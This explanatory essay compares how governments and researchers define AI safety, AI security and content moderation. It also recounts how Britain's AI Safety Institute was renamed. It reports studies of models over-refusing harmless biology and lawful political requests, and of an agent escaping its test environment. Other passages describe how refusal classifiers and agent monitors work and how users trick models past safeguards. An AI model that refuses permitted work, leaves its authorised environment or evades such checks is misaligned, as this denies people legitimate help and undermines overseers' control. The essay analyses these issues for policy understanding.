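# AI safety, AI security and content moderation in government AI policy

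## What do governments mean by AI safety, AI security and content moderation?

AI safety means preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In policy, AI security means protecting against hostile or criminal use of AI and against threats to the state, while engineers use the term for protecting AI systems themselves from attack. Content moderation means deciding which expression, lawful or unlawful, a service will carry, produce, limit or refuse. Censorship is the suppression of expression by a state, or by a company under state pressure, so a moderation rule can become censorship when a government requires it or pressures a company to adopt it.

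Governments discuss two dangers, misuse and loss of control, under both AI safety and AI security. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example to build a weapon or attack a network. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the authority of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot readily stop or correct. Governments are mainly concerned about these dangers in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

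Officials, engineers and philosophers sometimes use "AI safety", "AI security" and "content moderation" narrowly and sometimes broadly, and the switch is easy to miss.

### How much harm counts as a safety problem?

Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began with a broad view of AI safety. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), the UK government promised that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a government policy paper published the same month, named four areas for early testing: abilities that could help malicious actors, effects on society such as biased outputs and damage to trust in institutions, the strength of a system's own protections, and loss of control. By its first anniversary,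 the institute had narrowed its emphasis, writing that it focused particularly on "the gravest of risks".

American politicians have also used "safety" to mean different things. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) recounts that Kamala Harris, then vice president, called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk" in a speech at the time of Britain's 2023 AI summit. She meant threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American texts. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety involves independent audits and attention to harms such as discrimination. In California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, it mainly involves keeping certain models from causing mass casualties or major financial damage. A model could meet one text's standard for safety and fail the other's. Wang calls safety a "boundary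 object", a term loose enough for different communities to cooperate around without agreeing on a definition. A loose term helps governments agree on declarations, but it is much less helpful for writing a remit, the list of risks and tasks that a public body is told to work on.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the wide use of "AI safety". Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. These harms include bias, privacy breaches, misinformation and bioterrorism. They argue mainly against the Catastrophic Conception, which holds that the field deals only or mostly with disasters from future systems, and they cite researchers and organizations who describe the field this way. They also reject the idea that AI safety is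 a branch of safety engineering, because it would exclude theoretical work, such as research on whether capable AI agents would have reasons to seek power.

Part of their argument is about explanation. Most technical safety research runs on existing models and applies to harms of any size. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason that it produces bomb-making instructions, namely what was in its training text, and a definition that admits only the bombs misses the connection. The other part is practical. If only catastrophes count, work on present harms drops down the list automatically, its experts lose their seats in policy discussions, and companies can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. An obvious objection is that catastrophic risks would then get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would still come first wherever it did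 the most to reduce harm; it would just have to earn the place. (They suspect it often would not.)

The explanatory half of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is more convincing than the practical half. They compare a research community that they assume ranks projects by how much harm they prevent with communities that rank under an extra restriction, so the unrestricted community is almost certain to do at least as well. A real ministry has no agreed way to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a steady stream of biased decisions. Unlike an academic field, it also spends public money and can put pressure on companies, which gives it further reasons to need a boundary around safety. Once safety includes hate speech and misinformation, a government safety body has a reason to take an interest in the content AI systems produce.

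### Accident and attack

Engineers tend to divide the subject by intent instead. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as a system's capacity to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which lets Bob detect accidental changes. But an eavesdropper, Eve, could alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect that, Alice and Bob need a code computed with a secret key that only they hold. The damage to the message could be identical in both cases, but the checksum only protects against noise.

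Security analysis starts from an asset, an adversary who wants to obtain or corrupt it, and a weakness the adversary can exploit. Safety analysis doesn't require an adversary. A self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but vulnerable to remote hacking, and a medical system can keep its records secure but still harm patients through biased diagnoses. One kind of failure can also cause the other, as when someone hijacks the car and crashes it.

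Misuse is hard to classify under this scheme. Suppose a person asks a chatbot for help with a weapon and gets it. The person's intent to harm points to security, but nobody has attacked the system. Its data and its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are intact, and it did what its user asked. The fault lies in how the developer trained it, and Lin and colleagues include avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" among the safety aims for chatbots. If the same person first has to trick the model past its safeguards (the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help or taking unauthorized actions), Lin and colleagues count the episode as a security failure. The category therefore depends on whether the user had to trick the model, even if the weapon is the same. Lin and colleagues themselves place misuse at the intersection of safety and security.

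Other writers stipulate definitions, but they classify misuse in opposite ways. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, groups misuse with cyberattacks and keeps unintended failures separate, because anticipating an enemy and checking quality are different disciplines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit, calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It limits security to resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Under these definitions, preventing a chatbot from helping someone plan a poisoning is safety work, though a minister responsible for fighting crime would naturally call it security.

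Governments use security in the engineers' narrow sense as well as in a much wider one, and the British government has done both. In 2024 it consulted on protecting AI systems, and in the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* officials set aside both safety and the cyber risks that stem from AI. A virus that a criminal writes with a chatbot's help was thus outside the subject. The voluntary UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* that followed has the same focus on AI systems. But in February 2025, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the ministerial statement, which the website Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, put risks "from the models themselves" on the institute's list alongside malicious users. Security in that sense takes in loss of control, which had been a safety topic fifteen months earlier. (Chinese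 has one word, anquan, for both ideas, as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains.)

### Deciding what a system may say

Content moderation began with services that host other people's posts, where a company leaves a post up, takes it down or makes it harder to find. Moderating a chatbot is different because the company's own product writes the text. In the narrow sense, it means using filters to screen what users type and what the model returns. Lin and colleagues list such filters among the tools of AI safety, along with the training methods that align a model with human values.

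In the wide sense, content moderation covers any decision about what a model may output, such as which subjects it refuses to discuss, how it describes a disputed election, and whether it gives an opinion on abortion. This includes much safety work, because a text model affects the world largely through text. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, is both a safety measure and a restriction on output. Critics can therefore describe almost any safeguard as speech control, and companies can describe an unpopular editorial choice as a safeguard, but neither description settles whether a particular refusal was justified.

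### Sorting four cases

Asking who intends harm and what part the AI system plays is enough to classify many ordinary cases as AI safety, AI security or content moderation. In the table below, "agent" means an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer.

| Case | Does anyone intend harm? | Part the AI system plays | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user obtains help making a weapon | Yes, the user | Tool | Misuse |
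| An agent leaves its test environment | Not necessarily | Source of the unauthorized act | Loss of control |
| An outsider steals a model | Yes, the thief | Target | Security of the system |
| A chatbot gives a politically slanted answer | Not necessarily | Source of the expression | Content |

Theft is the easiest of these to classify, because every definition of security above covers it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also includes theft in its agenda, which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Those participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important task in the field. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues disclose that some of them work for firms that sell AI security services, which is a reason to treat the ranking with caution but hardly affects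 whether theft counts as a security problem. Theft can also lead to misuse, because a thief who has a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards.

The escaped agent is harder to classify, because definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the outcome must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and runs for an hour before engineers shut it down plausibly meets the European definition, because it was not reliably under direction, but it plainly does not meet Bengio and colleagues'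 definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that products already on the market might also meet the European definition.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the strict definition because catastrophes call for a different kind of emergency response from ordinary failures. But a term that applies only once recovery is nearly hopeless is of little use to a body that wants early warning. The middle definition covers an agent that acts outside its authority and that people cannot readily stop. It includes the hour-long escape only if the engineers struggled to stop the agent.

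Safety and security specialists also both treat the escaped agent as part of their field. Lin and colleagues would class it as a safety problem because there is no human attacker, and Bengio and colleagues list loss of control under malfunctions. But Gekker and colleagues want security teams to prepare for "self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. They have a point, because the defences (permissions, monitoring, isolation) are much the same as those a company would use against a hostile employee.

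The category of the slanted answer can depend on why it is slanted. If the model picked up a bias from its training text, the complaint is about content, since nobody attacked anything and probably nobody broke a law. If a foreign intelligence service used the chatbot to mass-produce the same paragraph for a covert campaign, it would be misuse. Britain's 2023 remit covered both cases, since it included biased outputs and disinformation campaigns. Bengio and colleagues now cover mainly the second. Their 2026 edition still covers manipulation, but it narrows the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability and no longer treats bias as a separate topic.

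### An image that is both content and crime

AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery falls under more than one category in the table. The output is a picture, and therefore a form of expression, so a service that blocks it is moderating content. Making or possessing it is also a crime in many countries, so a user who requests it is misusing the system. The developer may also bear some of the blame, even without intending harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found hundreds of abuse images in an open dataset used to train popular image generators. Engineers would call this unintended flaw a safety problem.

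Abuse imagery is itself the offence, unlike weapon instructions, which are dangerous because of what a reader may do next. Bengio and colleagues note that the imagery does harm even when everyone can see that it is synthetic. Labels and watermarks may help against political fakes, but they therefore do little against abuse imagery. The remaining option is to prevent its creation by cleaning the training data, filtering requests and outputs, and restricting access. Users can get round some of these measures with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

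So a government cannot coherently promise that its AI security body will fight this crime and also have nothing to do with content. It has to make a more exact promise, for instance that the body may deal with unlawful material but will leave lawful opinion alone. What that promise covers still depends on the country's criminal law, and criminal laws differ a good deal in what they forbid people to say.

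### What the label decides

Which public body handles an AI problem depends on how the problem is labelled. Cyber-security agencies and police deal with a stolen model, while a complaint about a slanted chatbot would more naturally go to a media or equality regulator, if any public body takes it. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests advanced models. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page.

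The powers a government can use on a problem depend on which agency is assigned to it. The UK government stated in 2023 that its AI Safety Institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies were to share information voluntarily. Police investigating abuse imagery, by contrast, can obtain search warrants and refer cases to prosecutors. Calling a problem a security matter does not by itself create such powers, but it makes the problem more likely to reach an agency that has them.

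Treating AI as a security matter also brings secrecy. In the 2023 paper, ministers argued that only governments can test AI for dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. They promised to share findings where that was safe. Gekker and colleagues want governments to pass classified intelligence to AI companies. Even *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a slide deck by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about a public code, carries a notice that the information is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption is trivial for slides, but it would matter more to someone trying to find out whether a security body had started to grade political opinions.

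A careless label can also make an AI system seem safer than it is. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that safety and security engineering each have their own assessment methods, and that people who borrow the vocabulary without the rigour can give the public false assurance. For example, a chatbot that has passed a test for weapons knowledge may be called "safe" in a headline, even though nobody checked whether it gives sound medical advice.

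Defining AI safety also leaves some subjects out. Chen, who directs policy at the research group Data & Society, argues that even a broad safety label leads governments to focus on audits, standards and reporting rules rather than on surveillance and the weakening of workers' power. He compares it with the Truman administration's "right to safety", which answered mob violence against Black Americans by modernizing the police and, according to the account he follows, left state violence unchallenged. The analogy proves little about AI ministries, but definitions do move subjects off the agenda, sometimes on purpose. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary who renamed the institute, told the UK Parliament that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". That may reassure people who fear that a state testing body will police opinion,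 but it also means that anyone wronged by a biased system has to seek help from another body.

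## Do the same technical safeguards serve safety and censorship?

A developer can use the same methods to make a model refuse requests for weapons instructions and for political criticism, so nobody can check a promise like Kyle's by looking at the technology. The difference is in the policy behind each refusal, who wrote it and who can inspect it. Safeguards against loss of control are mostly different, because they limit what an AI system does and only sometimes what a user may read.

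### How a model comes to refuse

A deliberate refusal starts with a written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that the AI company Anthropic built against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their policy, called a constitution, lists in plain English what the filters should allow and block. In the section on chemical weapons, for example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but restricts help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted content essential for limiting over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless or lawful request because a safeguard wrongly treats it as dangerous.

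The developer then turns the policy into examples. Sharma and colleagues generated requests covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers, using a language model trained only to be helpful. They translated and rephrased these to add variety and mixed in harmless material from outside contractors.

One use for such examples is to train the model itself. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, explains that reinforcement learning scores a model's answers for how desirable they are and trains the model to produce more of the kind that score well. The tendency to refuse is then encoded in the model's weights.

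Developers can also train a classifier, a separate program that estimates whether a text falls into a restricted category. In Anthropic's first version, one classifier read each request and another read the answer as the model wrote it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer once the estimate passed a threshold. A lower threshold stops more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones.

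Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that uses less compute. A small probe screens all traffic based on the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which checks both the request and the answer. The probe can have many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check.

Finally, developers can log requests, answers and classifier scores. Staff use these logs to find mistakes, adjust the threshold and investigate accounts that keep asking for dangerous help. Developers can also run a new classifier with blocking turned off and count how often it would have blocked something.

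### Changing the policy

The same method could censor political speech if someone changed the prohibited category from "acquiring restricted chemicals" to "ridiculing the head of state", and the permitted category from "explaining high-school chemistry" to "explaining how parliament works". Every later step could stay the same. A language model would write the examples, the classifier would learn from them, and the system would cut off a satirical poem as it was being generated. Sharma and colleagues count the ability to rewrite the categories as an advantage because it lets a developer respond to new threats.

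Some classifiers can apply a new policy without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents one that reads a policy at the moment of use and applies it to user messages, a model's answers or whole chats. Anyone may download and modify the classifier, and according to the announcement, "The developer always decides what policy to use." OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists both filtering a language model's inputs and outputs and labelling online content as uses. The same tool can therefore do AI safety work for a chatbot company and ordinary content moderation for a web forum. OpenAI intends it for safety purposes, but a government could write its own policy and also describe its purpose as safety.

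Neither company reports testing a filter for political criticism, so this is an inference from how the tools work. But at least one company has narrowed a chatbot's political answers after a government complained. India's government accused Google of acting illegally after its Gemini chatbot gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and Google then limited what Gemini would say about him for much of 2024. Jacob Mchangama, who directs The Future of Free Speech, describes this in FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*. If Google acted because of the accusation, this was censorship in the strict sense, since a company limited expression under state pressure.

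Mchangama objects more generally to what he calls "Preemptive Safetyism", which means blocking speech before anyone has created it. He would rather the law punish people who use AI for fraud or harassment. His argument is persuasive for political speech, because people can answer or ignore a bad leaflet after it appears. It is much less persuasive when the speech is instructions for making a nerve agent, because punishment would come after people had died. The same filter can therefore be justified under one policy but not another.

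The two policies also differ in how well anyone can check the results. A chemist can judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, but the only test for "unacceptable criticism" is the opinion of whoever wrote the rule. A company selling a chatbot also has a commercial reason to reduce wrong refusals, whereas a censor may be content if people learn to avoid the whole subject.

Outsiders can inspect some of these policies but not others. Sharma and colleagues published their constitutions but withheld some details of the method for security reasons. The Future of Free Speech reviewed eight large AI companies in 2025 and found that none meaningfully disclosed its training data and that they rarely published the instructions they gave to the people who score answers. Seven of the eight had rules on hate speech, but only the French company Mistral AI said precisely whom its rules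 protected, and none explained which legitimate aim the rules served.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the details of weapons safeguards secret, since they can help someone get around them. The case is weak for political restrictions, because knowing that a chatbot refuses to mock a king isn't dangerous. A developer could publish the list of restricted subjects and keep the examples and thresholds private, which would let the public see whether a weapons filter had been extended to political subjects.

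### A small error rate and a rare danger

Even a filter intended only to block dangerous requests will block some harmless ones, and when dangerous requests are rare, most of what it blocks may be harmless. In a hypothetical example, 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of them but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 99 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 51 blocked requests is dangerous.

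If the developer cuts the error rate to 0.05%, the filter still stops 99 dangerous requests but only about 500 harmless ones. Roughly one blocked request in six is now dangerous. In general, if a share p of requests is dangerous, and the filter catches a share s of those and wrongly blocks a share f of the others, the dangerous share of everything it blocks is:

p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, the false-positive rate f matters far more than the catch rate s. In the example, raising s from 99% to 100% would stop one more dangerous request, while the tenfold cut in f would spare about 4,500 people a needless refusal.

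A censor's filter can score well by the same formula. Suppose, again for illustration, that 10,000 of the million requests criticize the government, and that a filter with the original error rates targets them. It blocks 9,900 of these and 4,950 others, so two-thirds of the requests it blocks are ones the policy was aimed at. By that measure it is much more accurate than the weapons filter, but accuracy measures only how well a filter carries out its policy.

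Anthropic's published figures are close to the two error rates in the example. According to Anthropic, its first classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, but increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the newer system, gives 0.05% as the share of all traffic flagged. The difference matters little, because if any flagged requests were dangerous, the number of wrong refusals would be even smaller. But these are a company's measurements of its own product, and they cover only the weapons classifiers, not refusals that result from the model's own training.

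An average can also obscure which users the errors affect. A weapons filter may wrongly block a toxicologist's questions every week but will probably never block someone who asks for recipes.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

A single word often triggers over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which a programmer might ask in order to stop a program written in Python. A model can refuse because of the word "kill", and training it harder to refuse truly harmful requests can make this problem worse.

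The evidence is mixed on whether making a model safe requires it to wrongly refuse some harmless requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on OR-Bench, a test collection for measuring over-refusal. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless requests. Those rates had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the models complied with harmful requests, so models that refused more harmless requests were not reliably safer. Many of the wrong refusals concerned persuasion, political disagreement or socially sensitive subjects. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content".

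OR-Bench had earlier reported that, across 32 models, safer models did tend to refuse more harmless requests. Both results could be right, since the two studies tested different models. A comparison between companies also doesn't show what will happen when one company tightens its own safeguards. The newer result does show that some developers have kept both kinds of error low.

Biology is a harder test because harmless and dangerous work can look nearly identical. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three requests. Within each set, the protein-design task stayed the same and only the target changed, for instance from an ordinary human protein to one from the tuberculosis bacterium and then to a bacterial toxin. They gave all 141 requests to 19 models, five times each. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

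Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest refusal rate. The benign targets made up a third of the requests, so Kimi must have refused at least about 85% of those even if it refused everything else. On a separate set of 15 requests that any model should refuse, Kimi refused every time. A government that tested only dangerous requests would have ranked it among the safest models. Three other models each refused just one of their 75 attempts at the separate set.

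Weidener and colleagues therefore prefer to subtract a model's refusal rate on benign targets from its rate on the most dangerous ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the largest gap, at almost 79 points, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. The gap for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% smaller than for earlier versions, and the model was no better at spotting dangerous targets. The measure counts every refusal in the dangerous group as correct, even though those requests described legitimate research, so a model's score partly reflects how closely its refusals match official lists of dangerous organisms.

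Almost all of the Anthropic refusals in the study (99.8%) cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from a few standard templates along the access route, rather than from the model assessing each case. A scientist who receives a refusal cannot easily tell which of these produced it.

### How often models refuse lawful politics

The Future of Free Speech ran the best-known early test of political refusals in 2024. According to Mchangama, six chatbots refused more than 40% of 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics. (A 2024 article by Keary gives the number of prompts as 140.) When the test was repeated in 2025, the refusal rate was about 25%.

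Its larger successor, published in October 2025, tested eight models with 64 prompts each, 512 in all. The topics included reparations for racism, transgender athletes and the origin of COVID-19, and the researchers excluded anything illegal. In 24 of the prompts they asked for the arguments behind a position, and in the other 40 they asked for a Facebook post promoting one. They counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal, but not one that complied and added counterarguments.

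| Model | Arguments answered | Facebook posts written | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% |
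| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% |

The average refusal rate is about 17%. Anthropic's models answered 36% of the prompts in 2024 and 73% in the later round, while Google's rose from 46% to 91%. The prompts changed between rounds, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers also gave each model each prompt only once, in English, and chose the topics by agreement among themselves.

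Every non-Chinese model in the table would give arguments for a controversial view, and most hesitated only when asked to campaign for it. The two Chinese models refused to give arguments on topics sensitive in China. A company might defend the hesitation over campaigning as caution about mass-produced propaganda, but it means the software will explain an opinion without helping users spread it, and spreading opinions is a large part of politics.

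The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined whether refusals depend on whom the user wants to criticize. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested 10 models in March 2026, including one of Meta's. Using an Australian internet address, it sent requests in English about leaders and institutions in 10 places. Five actively enforce laws against criticizing authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The Board made each request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

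When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate was 16% for the permissive places and 59% for the restrictive ones, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0% and 30%, while Grok 4 Fast never refused. The models refused requests to justify or satirize violence at nearly the same rate for both groups, 94% and 92%. They therefore protected some governments from criticism more than others.

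The Board asked Claude Sonnet 4 for five flyers each against Donald Trump, King Charles and Xi Jinping. The model wrote all the flyers against Trump and Charles but refused all five against Xi, at one point claiming that it could not criticize "any other political leader". The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it refused.

Restrictive laws don't fully explain the pattern either. Taiwan has strong protection for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The sample has only 10 places, so a few unusual ones can change the averages a lot.

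The Board, which had switched off the cloud services' extra safety filters, could not determine the cause. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* summarizes two of the Board's suggestions, that the models may have absorbed biases from their training data or that the companies may have weighed their legal risks. If the first is correct, a model can repeat a state's restrictions without anyone having written a policy. PBS also reports a separate study by scholars at American universities, which found that US-built models can be influenced this way when they learn from foreign-language text that governments have shaped.

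This seriously limits how well safeguards can be judged by their policies. If nobody wrote a rule against mocking the Thai king, there is no document to publish, and only repeated testing will reveal the problem. The Board calls the effect "censorship-by-proxy", using "censorship" to mean more than state suppression. It wants companies to tell users when a law, a company rule or a government request has shaped an answer, and to disclose the requests they receive from governments. Both measures would help with deliberate restrictions, but not with biases a company hasn't noticed.

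### Limits on what an agent does

The usual safeguards against loss of control are harder to turn into censorship than a content policy, which can be made to restrict opinions by changing a few lines. For example, an agent that handles refunds for a shop might have permission to look up orders and pay out small sums, but not to change staff passwords. Isolation keeps it on a computer that can reach only the order database and the payment system. A monitor records each command, and stops the agent or asks a person for approval if it tries something outside its task. None of these controls affects what political material a customer may read, and changing the refund limit would not turn it into a rule about opinions.

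The separation is weaker for agents that find information or send messages for a user. If an agent searches the web, a list of approved websites keeps it away from unknown servers but also limits what the user can learn through it. A government could remove a newspaper from the list and call this a security measure. A ban on sending messages without approval may stop a runaway agent from contacting strangers, but it also lets whoever gives the approval decide what the user can publish through the agent.

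The overlap between safeguards for safety and for censorship is clearest in monitoring. When an AI agent deletes a folder, this is alarming only if the user didn't ask for it. To check, a monitor has to read the conversation as well as the command, and perhaps the emails and documents the agent was working on. Sharma and colleagues expect that developers could also extend their constitutions to cover misaligned models (models whose behaviour departs from what their developers intended). The same kind of classifier that reads what people type could then monitor agents for misaligned behaviour.

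People may not ask a model certain questions if they know someone may read them, even if the model would have answered. Developers can reduce this effect by storing an agent's commands separately from conversations, deleting both quickly and restricting who can search them. But an engineer investigating why an agent misbehaved will usually want the conversation as well as the commands, with records that go back a long way.

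## What changed when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute?

Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 with a remit that covered bias, misinformation, misuse and loss of control. In February 2025 Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI), told it not to work on bias or freedom of speech, and promised that its work would not change. The promise held for misuse and loss of control but not for bias. By the end of 2026, loss of control was the subject of the Institute's most prominent advice to the prime minister.

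### Two accounts of the first remit

The Institute grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, whose chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on to lead the new body, according to Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute*. The UK government's founding paper gave the Institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers put both safety and security in scope and asked the Institute to test advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers.

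Ministers took a broad view of effects on society, one of the four areas for early testing. The Institute would look at psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased reasoning and systemic discrimination, and it might do some of this after a model's release, using incident reports and usage data. The suggested research projects included two that a security agency would not normally take on, which were developing tools to find bias in training data and finding ways to stop personalised assistants from trapping users in filter bubbles.

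Officials had described the government's interests more narrowly when planning the summit where the Institute opened. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* limited the meeting to two areas of frontier AI safety and described misinformation, bias and discrimination as "best addressed" by existing international and domestic processes. A ministerial statement after the summit, which Parallel Parliament (2023) reproduces, singled out misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing".

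Some evidence supports the view that the Institute was always about security, but most of it comes from papers that set or reported the agenda of a two-day meeting. The founding paper is better evidence because it describes the Institute itself.

### The announcement and the letter

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks the name was meant to reflect: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Its work would include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and a planned law would ban owning AI tools optimised to make them. Kyle said in the release that the Institute's work "won't change".

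Ten days later he made a written statement to Parliament and wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. To support the name change, Kyle (2025) argued in the letter that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months and that the new name matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He offered no evidence of what the public expected. He also told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

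The three texts differ on two points that matter for the remit.

| Text | Bias and freedom of speech | Risks from the models themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | The Institute "will not focus on" them | No mention |
| Written statement, 24 February | The work "doesn't centre on" them | Included, with the Institute "critical to this mission" |
| Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | The Institute "will not focus on" them | Included in the closing paragraph |

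"Doesn't centre on" would allow some peripheral work on bias, while "will not focus on" comes closer to ruling it out. Kyle used both phrases on the same day, so the difference was probably not deliberate.

The letter mentions loss of control only in its closing paragraph. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report for the possibility that risks will come from AI models as well as from malicious people using them. He wrote that Britain did not yet know the full extent of these risks but could not "afford to ignore them". He assigned a team and a partner ministry to work on crime, but neither to work on these risks.

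On the day of the announcement, Meyer (2025) concluded in the Fortune report *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the Institute no longer seemed to be working on the danger of AI "running amok". This was a reasonable reading of the press release, which didn't mention that danger. The statement and the letter made his conclusion obsolete, but neither explains why the press release had left the subject out ten days earlier.

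### Critics and replies

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London AI research body, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the Institute's scope. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. He also complained that the government had promised to deal with such harms through the Institute, and that it was now unclear whether it still had any plan to do so. This second complaint is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on how serious anyone thinks bias is.

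Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that if the government stopped examining what companies train their models on, the most powerful internet platforms would make those decisions without democratic scrutiny. He told UKTN, a technology news site, that security and transparency support each other.

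The AI Now Institute, another research group, objected to the new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025). It interpreted the partnership as a move towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the systems' own cyber weaknesses would be dangerous. This interpretation went further than the announcement. Kyle described the partnership as a way to assess what advanced AI can do in sensitive areas of science, which is very different from putting it to military use.

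Hogarth had already defended the change in the press release that announced it, saying that the Institute's focus "from the start has been on security". A spokesperson for Kyle's department went further and told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute".

The spokesperson was right about freedom of speech, which is not among the four areas listed under "Evaluation priorities" in the UK government's founding paper, but wrong about bias, because the list includes biased outputs. Hogarth's version is easier to defend, since a body can focus on security and still do some work on bias. Meyer found that the Institute had worked on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on these topics. The department could more accurately have said that bias had been a smaller part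 of the Institute's work and that ministers had decided to end it.

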